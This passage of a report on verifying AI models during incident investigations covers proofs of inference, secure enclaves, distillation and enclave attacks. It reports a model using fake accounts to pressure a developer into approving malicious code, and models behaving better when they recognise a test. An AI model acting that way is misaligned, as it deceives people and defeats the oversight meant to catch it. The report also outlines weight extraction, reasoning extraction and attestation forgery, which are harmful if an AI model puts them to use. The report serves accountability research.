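If the model is also sold to the public, the investigator can send the same questions through an ordinary customer account and through the account provided for the investigation. Clearly different answers would suggest that the developer is treating the investigator differently, although the safeguards on the public version could also explain the difference.

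These tests are better at exposing careless substitutions than deliberate ones, because a determined developer can defeat them. The developer could recognise the test questions and send them to the original model, while a repaired model handles the replays. It could also retrain the model so narrowly that only the incident behaviour changes and every other answer looks the same. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which helped design a rival method for open-weight models, also warns that statistical fingerprints can be fooled.

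### Proofs of inference

Cryptography can give much stronger evidence. A proof of inference (inference means running a trained model) lets an outsider check that particular weights produced a particular answer, without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with academic and industry researchers and released in November. It works as follows:

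1. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes one exact set of weights.
2. The investigator sends a prompt and receives a reply.
3. The developer's computer produces a proof that the committed weights generated that reply.
4. The investigator checks the proof against the commitment on an ordinary processor.

FlashProve's proofs belong to a family called zkSNARKs and reveal nothing about the weights. A developer that used other weights could not produce a valid proof without breaking the cryptography or exploiting a flaw in the software.

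Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. The figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), except the cost of 300 short replays, which is calculated from them.

| Step | Reported cost | 300 replays of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model | 39 minutes |
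| Producing the proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip | About 47 minutes |
| Sending the proofs | About 19 megabytes each | About 5.6 gigabytes |
| Checking the proofs | About 17 seconds each | About 85 minutes |

The proofs take roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. That would be far too expensive for a service with millions of customers, but an investigator who needs a few hundred proofs could get them in an afternoon. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds for the same number when it handles requests in batches.

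The length of the text is a bigger obstacle than the cost. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, while many transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens. An investigator can't cut a long run into short pieces, because each step depends on the text before it. And if only short requests come with proofs, a developer could use the committed model for those and another model for the long ones. Other systems can handle more text. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reviews one from the company Attestable that accepts about 16,000 tokens for a model with 31 billion weights, which is enough for a conversation but not for a day's work by an agent.

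The software may also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used the proof checker Lean to verify the main security guarantees, but the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. This is mainly a risk for the developer, because a bug in that program might reveal information about the weights but should not make the investigator's checker accept a false proof.

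A proof shows that an answer came from the model the developer committed to, but not that this model was involved in the incident. Suppose an agent causes harm on 1 July, and the developer retrains the model on 5 July and publishes a commitment to the retrained version on 10 July. Every later proof would be valid, but it would apply to the retrained model rather than the one the agent used on 1 July. The proofs also don't cover the tools and filters around the model, where the fault may lie.

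To close the gap, the developer would need to have made the commitment before the incident and recorded which commitment applied to each request. Because FlashProve creates its proofs after the reply is finished, a developer that had kept the exact inputs and settings might be able to prove that the committed weights generated the incident text itself. The proof would be most convincing if the victim had its own record of that text. FlashProve's length limit currently rules out this approach for the long agent runs that cause many of the worst incidents.

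### The developer can see the questions

The developer can read and store ordinary queries, because the model has to process them as readable text on the developer's machine. If fifty versions of a prompt differ only in one line about passwords, the developer can guess what the investigator suspects and could adjust the model before the next batch.

Developers can promise to keep no records, but an outsider can't easily check such a promise. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes recent failures. In November the security company Dragos reported evidence that several services had mishandled private requests, including some sent under a "zero data retention" policy. OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to many such services, then removed 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for the policy. An investigator has even more reason for caution, since the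 promise would come from the company under investigation.

The investigator can hide the real questions among decoys, but if only one query in twenty is real, 300 replays require 6,000 queries. If the model is sold to the public, an ordinary customer account hides the investigator better, though the safeguards on customer accounts may block the replays.

Computing on encrypted or divided data can also hide the question from the developer, but this is generally far too slow for the largest models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes using the same privacy to help verify which model ran. This makes sense because a developer that can't tell test questions from real ones can't easily give honest answers only to the tests. Secure enclaves are another way to keep the questions private.

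### The model may recognise a test

A replay never exactly matches the incident. The clock may show the wrong date, websites may be missing, and the other people in the conversation may be simulated. A capable model may notice these differences and behave better than it would in real use. If it does, 300 replays without misbehavior show only that the model behaves well when the situation looks like a replay.

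In an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. An investigator who sees only text is unlikely to settle such a question if two expert teams with good access can't agree on it.

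Investigators can't reconnect the model to the internet to make the replay realistic, because the model might harm someone again. It is safer to start from the recorded transcript, so that everything up to the crucial step is genuine, and simulate only what follows. The raw chain of thought may show whether the model mentions a test, though a model could suspect one without writing it down.

The problem is less serious when the incident began as a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on hacking exercises, and the Claude models in Anthropic's September assessment had been told they were in a simulation. In these cases, a replay that looks like a test is close to the original conditions. Such a replay would be much less faithful if an assistant had harmed a real customer during a long, messy conversation.

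### How queries can expose part of the weights

Query-only access keeps the weights file away from the investigator, but the model's answers reveal some information about the weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) shows how much could be learned through the public interfaces of the time.

A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If the list has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, the scores can vary in only 2,000 independent ways, because the layer computes them all from the same 2,000 numbers. An attacker who collects the full scores for a few thousand different prompts can count these independent ways to find the length of the list. With a little more algebra, the attacker can also recover the last layer's weights, apart from an unknown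 change of coordinates.

The interfaces returned only the probabilities of the few most likely words, but they also let customers raise the score of any word they chose. Carlini and colleagues could work out the complete set of scores by pushing different words to the top in turn. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

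The attack recovered only one layer of the model, which is far from a working copy. In an investigation, the developer should still be careful about which features it offers together. If an investigator needs the probabilities of the words in a transcript, the developer can provide those without revealing the other scores or letting the investigator change them.

Tools that return internal values need more care. A layer that multiplies 8,192 inputs by its weights to produce 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights. Anyone who sees about 8,192 suitable examples, each a full set of inputs and their outputs, can solve for nearly exact values of all the weights. If a tool returned every internal value, it would therefore reveal the weights layer by layer. The tool could instead return a single score, such as how strongly a pattern was active, and the investigator would lose little.

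### Distillation

Distillation needs no special features, because the attacker trains another model on the target model's ordinary answers. Developers reported several large campaigns in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. According to MeriTalk, three US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September.

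Later that month, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' raw reasoning, which it normally hides from customers. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. It attributed the core of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI but published no technical evidence for this.

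METR's team arrived at OpenAI's offices the next day to read raw reasoning in bulk. The timing may help explain why OpenAI strictly limited how many excerpts the report could contain.

OpenAI has since offered some evidence that exact reasoning is especially valuable. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, an OpenAI paper summarised by O'Shei, found that smaller models learned coding and security tasks better from exact reasoning than from summaries. OpenAI also reported that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that hidden reasoning makes it harder for customers to notice when an agent is going wrong. Incident investigators have the same complaint, but a developer can make an exception for a handful of named people.

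A leak from an investigator could also expose information with better legal protection than anything a normal customer sees, because investigators would ask for full reasoning and token probabilities that the developer keeps private. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers trade secret law a poor fit for distillation from ordinary answers, since any customer could get the same kind of output, but it thinks the case would be different for these private outputs.

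The investigator's own queries are a small risk by comparison. Even the 9,400 runs needed to test one suspicious sentence are few compared with 13 million exchanges, although a single agent run can involve hundreds of exchanges. Theft of the investigator's key is a bigger risk. The person who stole METR's key in March used it for three weeks. A similar key to a model with its raw reasoning exposed and its safeguards off would be far more valuable to a rival.

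### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. It restricts a thief and an investigator alike.

| Limit | A thief's total in three weeks | Time for 300 replays | Time for 9,400 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs a day | 2,100 runs | 3 days | 94 days |
| 1,000 runs a day | 21,000 runs | Under a day | About 10 days |

An investigator limited to 100 runs a day can find a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs but can't test what causes it within eight weeks, the length of METR's agreement with Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators may never reach statistically significant results under the usage limits that apply to ordinary customers. Decoy questions also count towards the limit, so they would leave fewer runs for the investigation.

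Automatic defences can also mistake an investigation for an attack. Anthropic treats large numbers of repetitive prompts that target one narrow ability as a typical sign of distillation, and replaying an incident 9,400 times looks much like that. The developer therefore has to exempt the investigator's account by name. It also has to verify the investigator's identity, since Anthropic found that attackers often set up fraudulent accounts through programmes such as those for security researchers.

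A developer could limit how much text leaves its systems instead of limiting the number of runs. An automatic grader on its machines could check each replay for the forbidden action and return "yes" or "no", with full transcripts for only a small random sample. The investigator could then run thousands of replays, but a thief who stole the investigator's key would get very little text to train on. The investigator would have to write or inspect the grader and use the sample to check its verdicts. The developer would also learn exactly which behaviour the investigator was looking for.

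## Secure enclaves

Under query-only access, the developer can read the investigator's questions. A secure enclave could hide the questions from the developer without giving the investigator a copy of the weights. Both sides send their secrets to a protected area of one computer, which runs a program they both approved and releases only the results they agreed on.

Cryptographers illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. Each enters a figure into a machine that both trust, and the machine outputs the name of the richer one and deletes the figures. The hard part is giving the millionaires good reasons to trust the machine.

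### How an enclave works

Companies usually encrypt data on disks and in transit, but a processor has to work on readable data, so whoever runs an ordinary computer can normally read its memory. With an enclave, a cloud company may run the chip while the chip's maker secures it and the customer controls the data, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave puts in memory. The key stays in hardware that software can't read, and it disappears when the enclave stops. An operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer it.

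Encrypted memory doesn't protect the data if the program inside the enclave sends it out, so the parties need to know exactly which program is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before handing over control, from the lowest-level code up to the program itself. These hashes make up the measurement, which changes if someone changes one line of the program.

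The chip then signs the measurement with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. The signed statement, called a remote attestation, includes a random number supplied by whoever requested it, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. It also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, and only the enclave can decrypt data encrypted with that key.

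A measurement is just a number, so the parties also need to know which program it belongs to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends reproducible builds, which give anyone who compiles the published source code exactly the same file, and therefore the same measurement.

Each party keeps its material encrypted until it has checked the attestation. It sends the enclave the decryption key only if the measurement in the attestation matches that of the program it approved.

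Finally, an output filter limits what can leave the enclave, for example to a count, a yes or no, or a fixed amount of text. The filter is part of the approved program, not the hardware. Attestation confirms only that the approved program is running, so it would not prevent a leak if the developer carelessly approved a program that sent out all the weights.

### An investigation inside an enclave

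Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer database, and the investigator suspects that a sentence in an email set it off. With the rates from the earlier example (1% with the sentence and 0.5% without it), testing this takes about 4,700 runs of each version. An enclave could handle this as follows:

1. The two sides write a program that replays two versions of a prompt, checks each run for a forbidden action and counts the results. They try it out on a stand-in model with made-up prompts.
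2. A cloud company starts an enclave with this program. Each side requests an attestation and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and releases the key to the enclave. The investigator does the same with the two prompts and a description of the forbidden action.
4. The program decrypts everything inside the enclave. It computes the hash of the weights and compares it with the hash that the developer deposited with an outside body before the incident.
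5. The program runs 9,400 replays with a simulated inbox and database, since the enclave has no internet connection.
6. The filter releases two counts, such as 47 and 24, and confirms that the hashes match.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the memory key disappears.

The developer knows that the investigator compared two prompts, but not which sentence differed or which action counted as misbehaviour. The investigator has tested the weights without seeing any of them. The two counts of misbehaviour, one for each prompt, contain about 26 bits of information, while a model with a trillion weights contains about 16 trillion bits.

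The enclave computes the hash itself, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on the developer's staff for it, but there must still be a hash deposited in time to compare it with. Attestation covers the code running in the enclave, not whether the material people load into it is genuine. Without an earlier hash, a developer could upload a repaired model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that auditors who use an enclave know they are testing the correct weights. No hash, even an earlier one, would reveal that the developer had left out half the logs.

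Approving the code can also be awkward, because the code that runs a model may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code, provided a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. These would be elementary steps, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave. The investigator could then be fairly confident that the hidden code doesn't leak the questions, but wouldn't know exactly what it does to the answers.

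### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the test, which was deliberately small. It used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of AISI's confidential tests. The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

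Agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants said they saw too much technical detail and wanted something as simple as the lock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection.

The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the whole procedure together, but neither put a secret at risk. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would be unlikely to accept for its best model.

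### The August 2026 pilot

The next pilot used real secrets, including the private weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model supplied by Google DeepMind. Two evaluators tested the model. AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside checks of AI companies, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore.

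As Isaac, Messing and Lum explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), the pilot's main aim was to keep test questions out of the model's training data. A model that has seen the questions can score well without having the ability or safeguards being tested. The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

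According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's own staff decrypted and judged the responses. An incident investigator could replay prompts in much the same way.

But the evaluators still had to trust Google a great deal. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and operated the services that signed and checked the attestation. Some of its code for running the model was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source, because Google builds it with private signing keys.

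These weaknesses matter less for a benchmark, where the main worry is that prompts accidentally end up in training data. An investigator has to consider that the developer may want to learn the questions or influence the answers, so someone other than the developer should run the cloud and check the attestation.

The pilot was also small, using a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would need 25 H100s just to store its weights. Trask and colleagues name clusters of protected GPUs as the next step. The 2024 team had already warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could reveal proprietary information.

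### Access to internal values

Neither pilot gave the evaluator white-box access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that outsiders need to examine a model's internals to find hidden risks. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has since designed an enclave for this purpose. Its design lets an outsider do four things:

- record selected internal values while the model runs;
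- strengthen or weaken a pattern of activity to see how the behaviour changes;
- see which of the model's specialised parts handled each piece of text;
- calculate which parts of the input influenced an answer most.

An investigator could use the first two to suppress the model's apparent awareness of a test and rerun the incident. The design also monitors and restricts outgoing data.

Pour Demain tested the method on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves, report that the protection made this kind of analysis about 33% slower and ordinary use of the model about 7% slower. Most of the difference arises because the analysis tool makes the processor and the GPU exchange many more messages, which they have to encrypt.

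A 33% increase in running time is minor for an investigator, since a ten-hour job would take a little over 13 hours. The analysis tool can slow the work more than the enclave does. In another set of timings from the same post, switching on the tool without an enclave made a task take about 3.5 times as long.

This work shows that the hardware can handle a large model, but Pour Demain used public weights, so no developer had to decide which internal values it was willing to reveal. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design. It says that the underlying enclaves are ready for use, but that engineers still have to build and test the layer that would reveal useful signals without exposing the raw weights.

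### Work by governments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to study these methods. On 27 March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and OpenMined. The agreement covers evaluations in which the data, the model or the tests must stay confidential, and NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards. NIST gave no timetable, was not a partner in the August pilot, and does not seem to have published any results by early December.

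*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations use. The pilots are consistent with this gap. The technology has been used on one small secret model and one large public one, but apparently not in an incident investigation.

### Trust in the chip maker and the cloud operator

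All of an enclave's guarantees depend on the secrets inside the chip. If they leak, or if the manufacturer misuses the keys that certify its chips, no one can rely on an attestation. The manufacturer also writes the chip's lowest layers of code, which outsiders can't rebuild from source.

Trask and colleagues consider this risk tolerable. They argue that a cloud operator and a chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, which is unlikely if they have little reason to. They add that the closed code is identical for every customer, so an operator can't use it to target one victim.

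Both arguments have weaknesses. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a flaw that Google found in some AMD chips in February 2025 and that made it possible to load malicious low-level code. An operator who exploited it could have treated one customer differently from the rest. AMD has issued a fix, but a similar flaw may exist elsewhere. The blog also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from an enclave by observing its encrypted memory.

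In 2025 researchers showed that an operator with access to the hardware can sometimes break the protection alone, which the argument about collusion assumes is impossible.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

The attacks target three widely used enclave technologies: Intel's SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP. Each attack required the attacker to physically access the machine and attach a device to its memory.

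Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that used a device costing less than €50 to extract sensitive data from protected servers. The device worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University then broke Intel SGX's attestation with less than $1,000 of equipment, as described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

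In October 2025 the same two universities disclosed an attack on the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that the equipment for this attack also cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and a dishonest operator has both.

| Attack | What the researchers showed | Memory |
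|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | They could extract protected data from servers with Intel and AMD enclaves | DDR4 |
| WireTap | They could steal the key that signs SGX attestations | DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | They could forge attestations for SGX and TDX, and extract secret keys from a machine protected by SEV-SNP | DDR5 |

A forged attestation may do more damage than a single theft of data. Someone who has the signing key can claim that approved code is running in an enclave when there is no enclave. Chuang and colleagues ran work on an unprotected GPU while passing the checks for Nvidia's protected GPUs. A developer that trusted such a machine would send its weights to a computer the attacker could read. The August 2026 pilot relied on Intel TDX to protect its main processor.

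Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. SecurityWeek also reported that, after the earlier Battering RAM attack, Intel had pointed to an encryption feature in some of its processors that can give additional protection, and had urged customers to secure their machines physically. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its main server processors and the newer Xeon 6 among those affected, and does not change the company's position.

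Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory, so the researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some services have begun to check where a machine is, accepting an attestation only from a known data centre, or only from particular processors whose location someone has verified.

The vendors' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and curious administrators. But it is a serious limitation in an investigation, where the machine's owner may be a party to the dispute. Who houses the machine then determines what a physical attack could expose.

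| Who houses the machine | What a successful physical attack could give that party |
|---|---|
| The developer | The investigator's questions, and a way to fake the results |
| The investigator | The model weights |
| A third party | Both sides' secrets |

An enclave on the developer's premises adds little risk to the weights, since the developer already has them. If the investigator houses the machine, a thief who breaks in might be able to extract the weights, so the developer would still depend on the investigator's locks and staff. A neutral data centre seems the best choice for most investigations, provided both sides can inspect the machine beforehand and watch the room through their own cameras.

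The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the technology as an effective complement to encrypting data on disks and in transit, but concludes that it is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system. Cryptographic proofs of inference don't depend on chip makers as enclaves do, but they can't yet handle long agent runs.

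### How much can leave with the results

Even a perfect enclave has to release something, and a developer will want to know how much of its model could leave with the results. Suppose the investigator receives a thousand results of 1 kilobyte each from a model that takes up 2 terabytes:

1,000 × 1 KB ÷ 2 TB = 1/2,000,000

If malicious code filled every result with stolen weights, the thief would still have only a two-millionth of the model.

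Internal values are far larger. In a model with 120 layers, each of which produces 8,192 two-byte numbers for every token, the values come to about 2 megabytes per token:

2 TB ÷ 2 MB per token = 1,000,000 tokens

Many transcripts in the Hugging Face case were longer than that. An investigator who exported all the internal values from one such run would receive more data than the weights contain.

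These values aren't the weights, but Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have reason to keep them private if someone could use them to reconstruct the model. About 8,192 examples can reveal one layer's weights, and the exported values for those examples would take up about 16 gigabytes, so an export limit that is small compared with the model could still be too high.

The investigator can avoid most of this danger by exporting only a summary. If the summary is one two-byte score per token, a million tokens produce 2 megabytes instead of 2 terabytes.

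Malicious code could hide part of a secret in the digits of a numerical result that nobody reads. A percentage rounded to a whole number has 101 possible values, so it can carry less than 7 bits of information. Adding 15 decimal places makes room for about 50 more bits. A good filter therefore rounds results as much as possible while keeping them precise enough to answer the question. It should also release them at fixed times, since a program could signal something by finishing early or late.

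*Auditor in a box*, a proposal for audits inside enclaves, goes further and suggests programs that return a single bit, such as a yes or no answer. At one bit per second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about 500,000 years, but a 200-character formula is only 1,600 bits and would take less than half an hour. Someone therefore still has to review the code for queries designed to extract a secret.

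The developer may want to read every result before it leaves the enclave, but the results could help the developer guess the investigator's next question. The two sides could instead let the filter release results automatically and keep an encrypted copy, which the developer could open after the investigation to check that nobody had abused the arrangement.

### Each new program needs approval

The main drawback for an investigator is the loss of freedom to follow a lead, because both sides have to approve each program before it runs and the investigator's next question usually depends on the last answer. In the 2024 pilot, people spent nearly 27 minutes on a program that involved no real secrets. In 2026, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review still caused more delay than the computing.

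If each approval takes two working days, investigators can ask about 20 questions in sequence over eight weeks. That may be enough to test a few clear hypotheses, but investigators rarely begin with them. METR's team learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, so before then nobody could have written a program to count that agent's orders.

The approval rule is less restrictive for replays, because the prompts are private data rather than code. Once a program that compares two prompts is approved, an investigator could use it to test hundreds of suspicious sentences without asking again. A new kind of analysis, such as measuring a different internal pattern or comparing checkpoints, would need new approval. The developer could reduce delays by approving a broad set of tools at the start and keeping a reviewer on call.

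Logs are harder to protect, because an investigator learns from them mainly by reading them. *Auditor in a box* proposes putting a language model inside the enclave to read private data and answer questions that both sides have approved. The model would have public weights, so both sides could examine it.

An AI model reading logs inside the enclave can make mistakes that nobody outside can see. METR's team could check its analysis agents' judgements against the transcripts. If it had received only a yes or no from an enclave, it would have had to accept the answer or request another program. The logs may also contain text that manipulates the model. If the model is public, a developer could test wording on its own copy until it found some that reliably fooled the model. *Auditor in a box* suggests choosing at random among several models at the last moment, so that the same wording would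 have to fool them all.

Under the proposal, if the enclave's model wrongly reports a violation, the accused side can appeal by submitting a further question whose answer would clear it. The enclave runs that question under the same rules. This works best when the data contains evidence of innocence. A developer whose logs have expired may have no such evidence, even if it did nothing wrong.

*Auditor in a box* still relies on a person with access to the company's data and part of its code to work out which questions are worth asking. That person would then turn a question into a program that runs regularly in the enclave, and return occasionally to check that it is still connected to the real systems. This suggests that incident investigators should explore the logs at the developer's premises and use the enclave for tests they need to keep private. The enclave could also be useful after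 the report, for example to check weekly whether the developer still rewards the behaviour that caused the incident.

The prototype is far from ready for that. Anyone can currently sign in as both sides of a dispute, and nobody with a real interest in breaking the protection has tried.

### What nuclear inspectors can learn about a warhead

Arms control experts have long worked on a similar problem. A country that promises to dismantle warheads may have to show inspectors that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Radiation measurements can help confirm this, but the full readings would also reveal design secrets.

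One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and shows only whether the object passes. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002. A typical barrier checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than an agreed amount. It then lights a green or red lamp without revealing the readings.

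The host country fears that the device secretly records the readings, while the inspectors fear that it shows green whatever the readings are. The two sides can design the device together and build several copies, and the inspectors then take apart some chosen at random. This serves the same purpose as attestation but doesn't require a chip maker's signature.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser used the 6502, the 1970s processor in the Apple II home computer, to build an experimental barrier for warhead inspections. Its designers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage an inspection decades later, and the chip is simple enough for experts to examine thoroughly. A large AI model can't run on such a chip, but an output filter might. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar division, with powerful hardware for heavy computing and small, simple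 devices for hashing, comparing results and controlling what data leaves. The design requires guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring, but not chips that both sides trust.

In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never hold the secret readings. Inspectors send neutrons through an object and count how many reach each detector. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 700 to another. The host secretly preloads the detectors with 700 and 300 counts, so a genuine warhead brings both to about 1,000. The inspectors see the same total on every detector and learn nothing about the design. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through to the first detector, the total there is 1,200, and the inspectors know something is wrong.

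A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a fake warhead. To catch this, the inspectors also test a genuine reference warhead and randomly choose which set of preloaded detectors to use on each object. A set prepared for the fake has an even chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where it would give the wrong total. Researchers demonstrated the basic method in 2016 with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. No arms control treaty has used either this method or an information barrier to confirm real warheads.

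Both methods suit inspectors who know in advance the one fact they need. An incident investigator is in a similar position when checking whether a sealed model is the one that caused the damage, and an enclave could output the result as a single bit. But finding out why the model caused the damage takes many questions, most of which the investigator can't list at the start.

The neutron method also depends on a genuine reference warhead, just as an enclave's hash check depends on a genuine record of the incident model. Arms control experts have suggested that inspectors choose the reference warhead at random from missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm those with fakes. Similarly, an outside body could choose dates on which to record the hashes of AI models in daily use, before anyone knows which model will cause an incident.

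## Time-limited custody of a copy

An investigator with time-limited custody of the weights can run any test without asking, whereas an enclave runs only the programs that both sides have approved. The investigator must delete or return its copy when the agreed period ends.

### Custody, preservation and escrow

Preservation means sealing a copy so that the evidence survives. The developer often does this itself, sometimes under a court order. In May 2025, for example, an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would normally have deleted, because news publishers suing the company over copyright might need them.

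In escrow, a third party holds a copy until an agreed event happens. Companies that depend on a supplier's software often ask the supplier to put the source code in escrow, so they can maintain the software if the supplier goes bankrupt. For an AI model, the event could be a serious incident or a court order.

| Arrangement | Who holds the copy | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Usually the developer | Nobody, while it stays sealed |
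| Escrow | A third party | Nobody, until the agreed event |
| Custody | The investigator | The investigator, for the agreed period |

A developer could use all three in turn, sealing a copy of the model on the day of the incident, depositing it with an escrow agent, and letting the investigator open it once a secure room is ready. A well-encrypted file is useless to a thief without the key, so most of the danger would begin when the investigator opened the copy.

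### What only custody allows

When an investigator has custody of a copy, the developer doesn't know when tests take place or what they involve, so it can't substitute a repaired model or prepare an answer to the results. An enclave also hides the investigator's questions, but only custody hides the kind of test as well.

Custody also lets the investigator alter the model without the developer's permission. Suppose a developer says it has fixed a model that used to delete customers' files. An investigator with a copy could retrain the repaired model on a few examples of careless file handling. If the old behaviour returns after 20 examples, while a similar model that never had the fault needs 2,000 to develop it, the repair probably suppressed the behaviour without removing its cause. The investigator could also try a removal experiment, disabling part of the model to check whether the misbehaviour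 stops. A developer could allow both experiments on its own premises, but it might refuse one that was likely to embarrass it.

The evidence also survives if the developer deletes or alters its own copy. This can happen without dishonesty, since staff may clear out old checkpoints to save storage. A hash deposited with an outside body can reveal that a file has changed, but it can't restore the original.

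The developer still supplies the copy, so the investigator needs a hash recorded early to confirm that it is the incident model. The weights also come without the training data unless the developer adds it. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with both the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. The exercise doesn't show how well the first team would have done with the weights alone.

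Installing an unfamiliar model takes time too. If it takes ten days, a two-week custody period leaves four days for the investigation. The two sides could instead start the period when the copy gives the expected answers to a set of test prompts, but the investigator would then hold the weights for longer.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

Hurel and colleagues list "Access Persistence" as a security risk of outside evaluation, and time-bound access as a principle for reducing such risks. A developer can easily close an account on its own system when the time is up, but it can't easily check that an investigator has kept no copy of a file.

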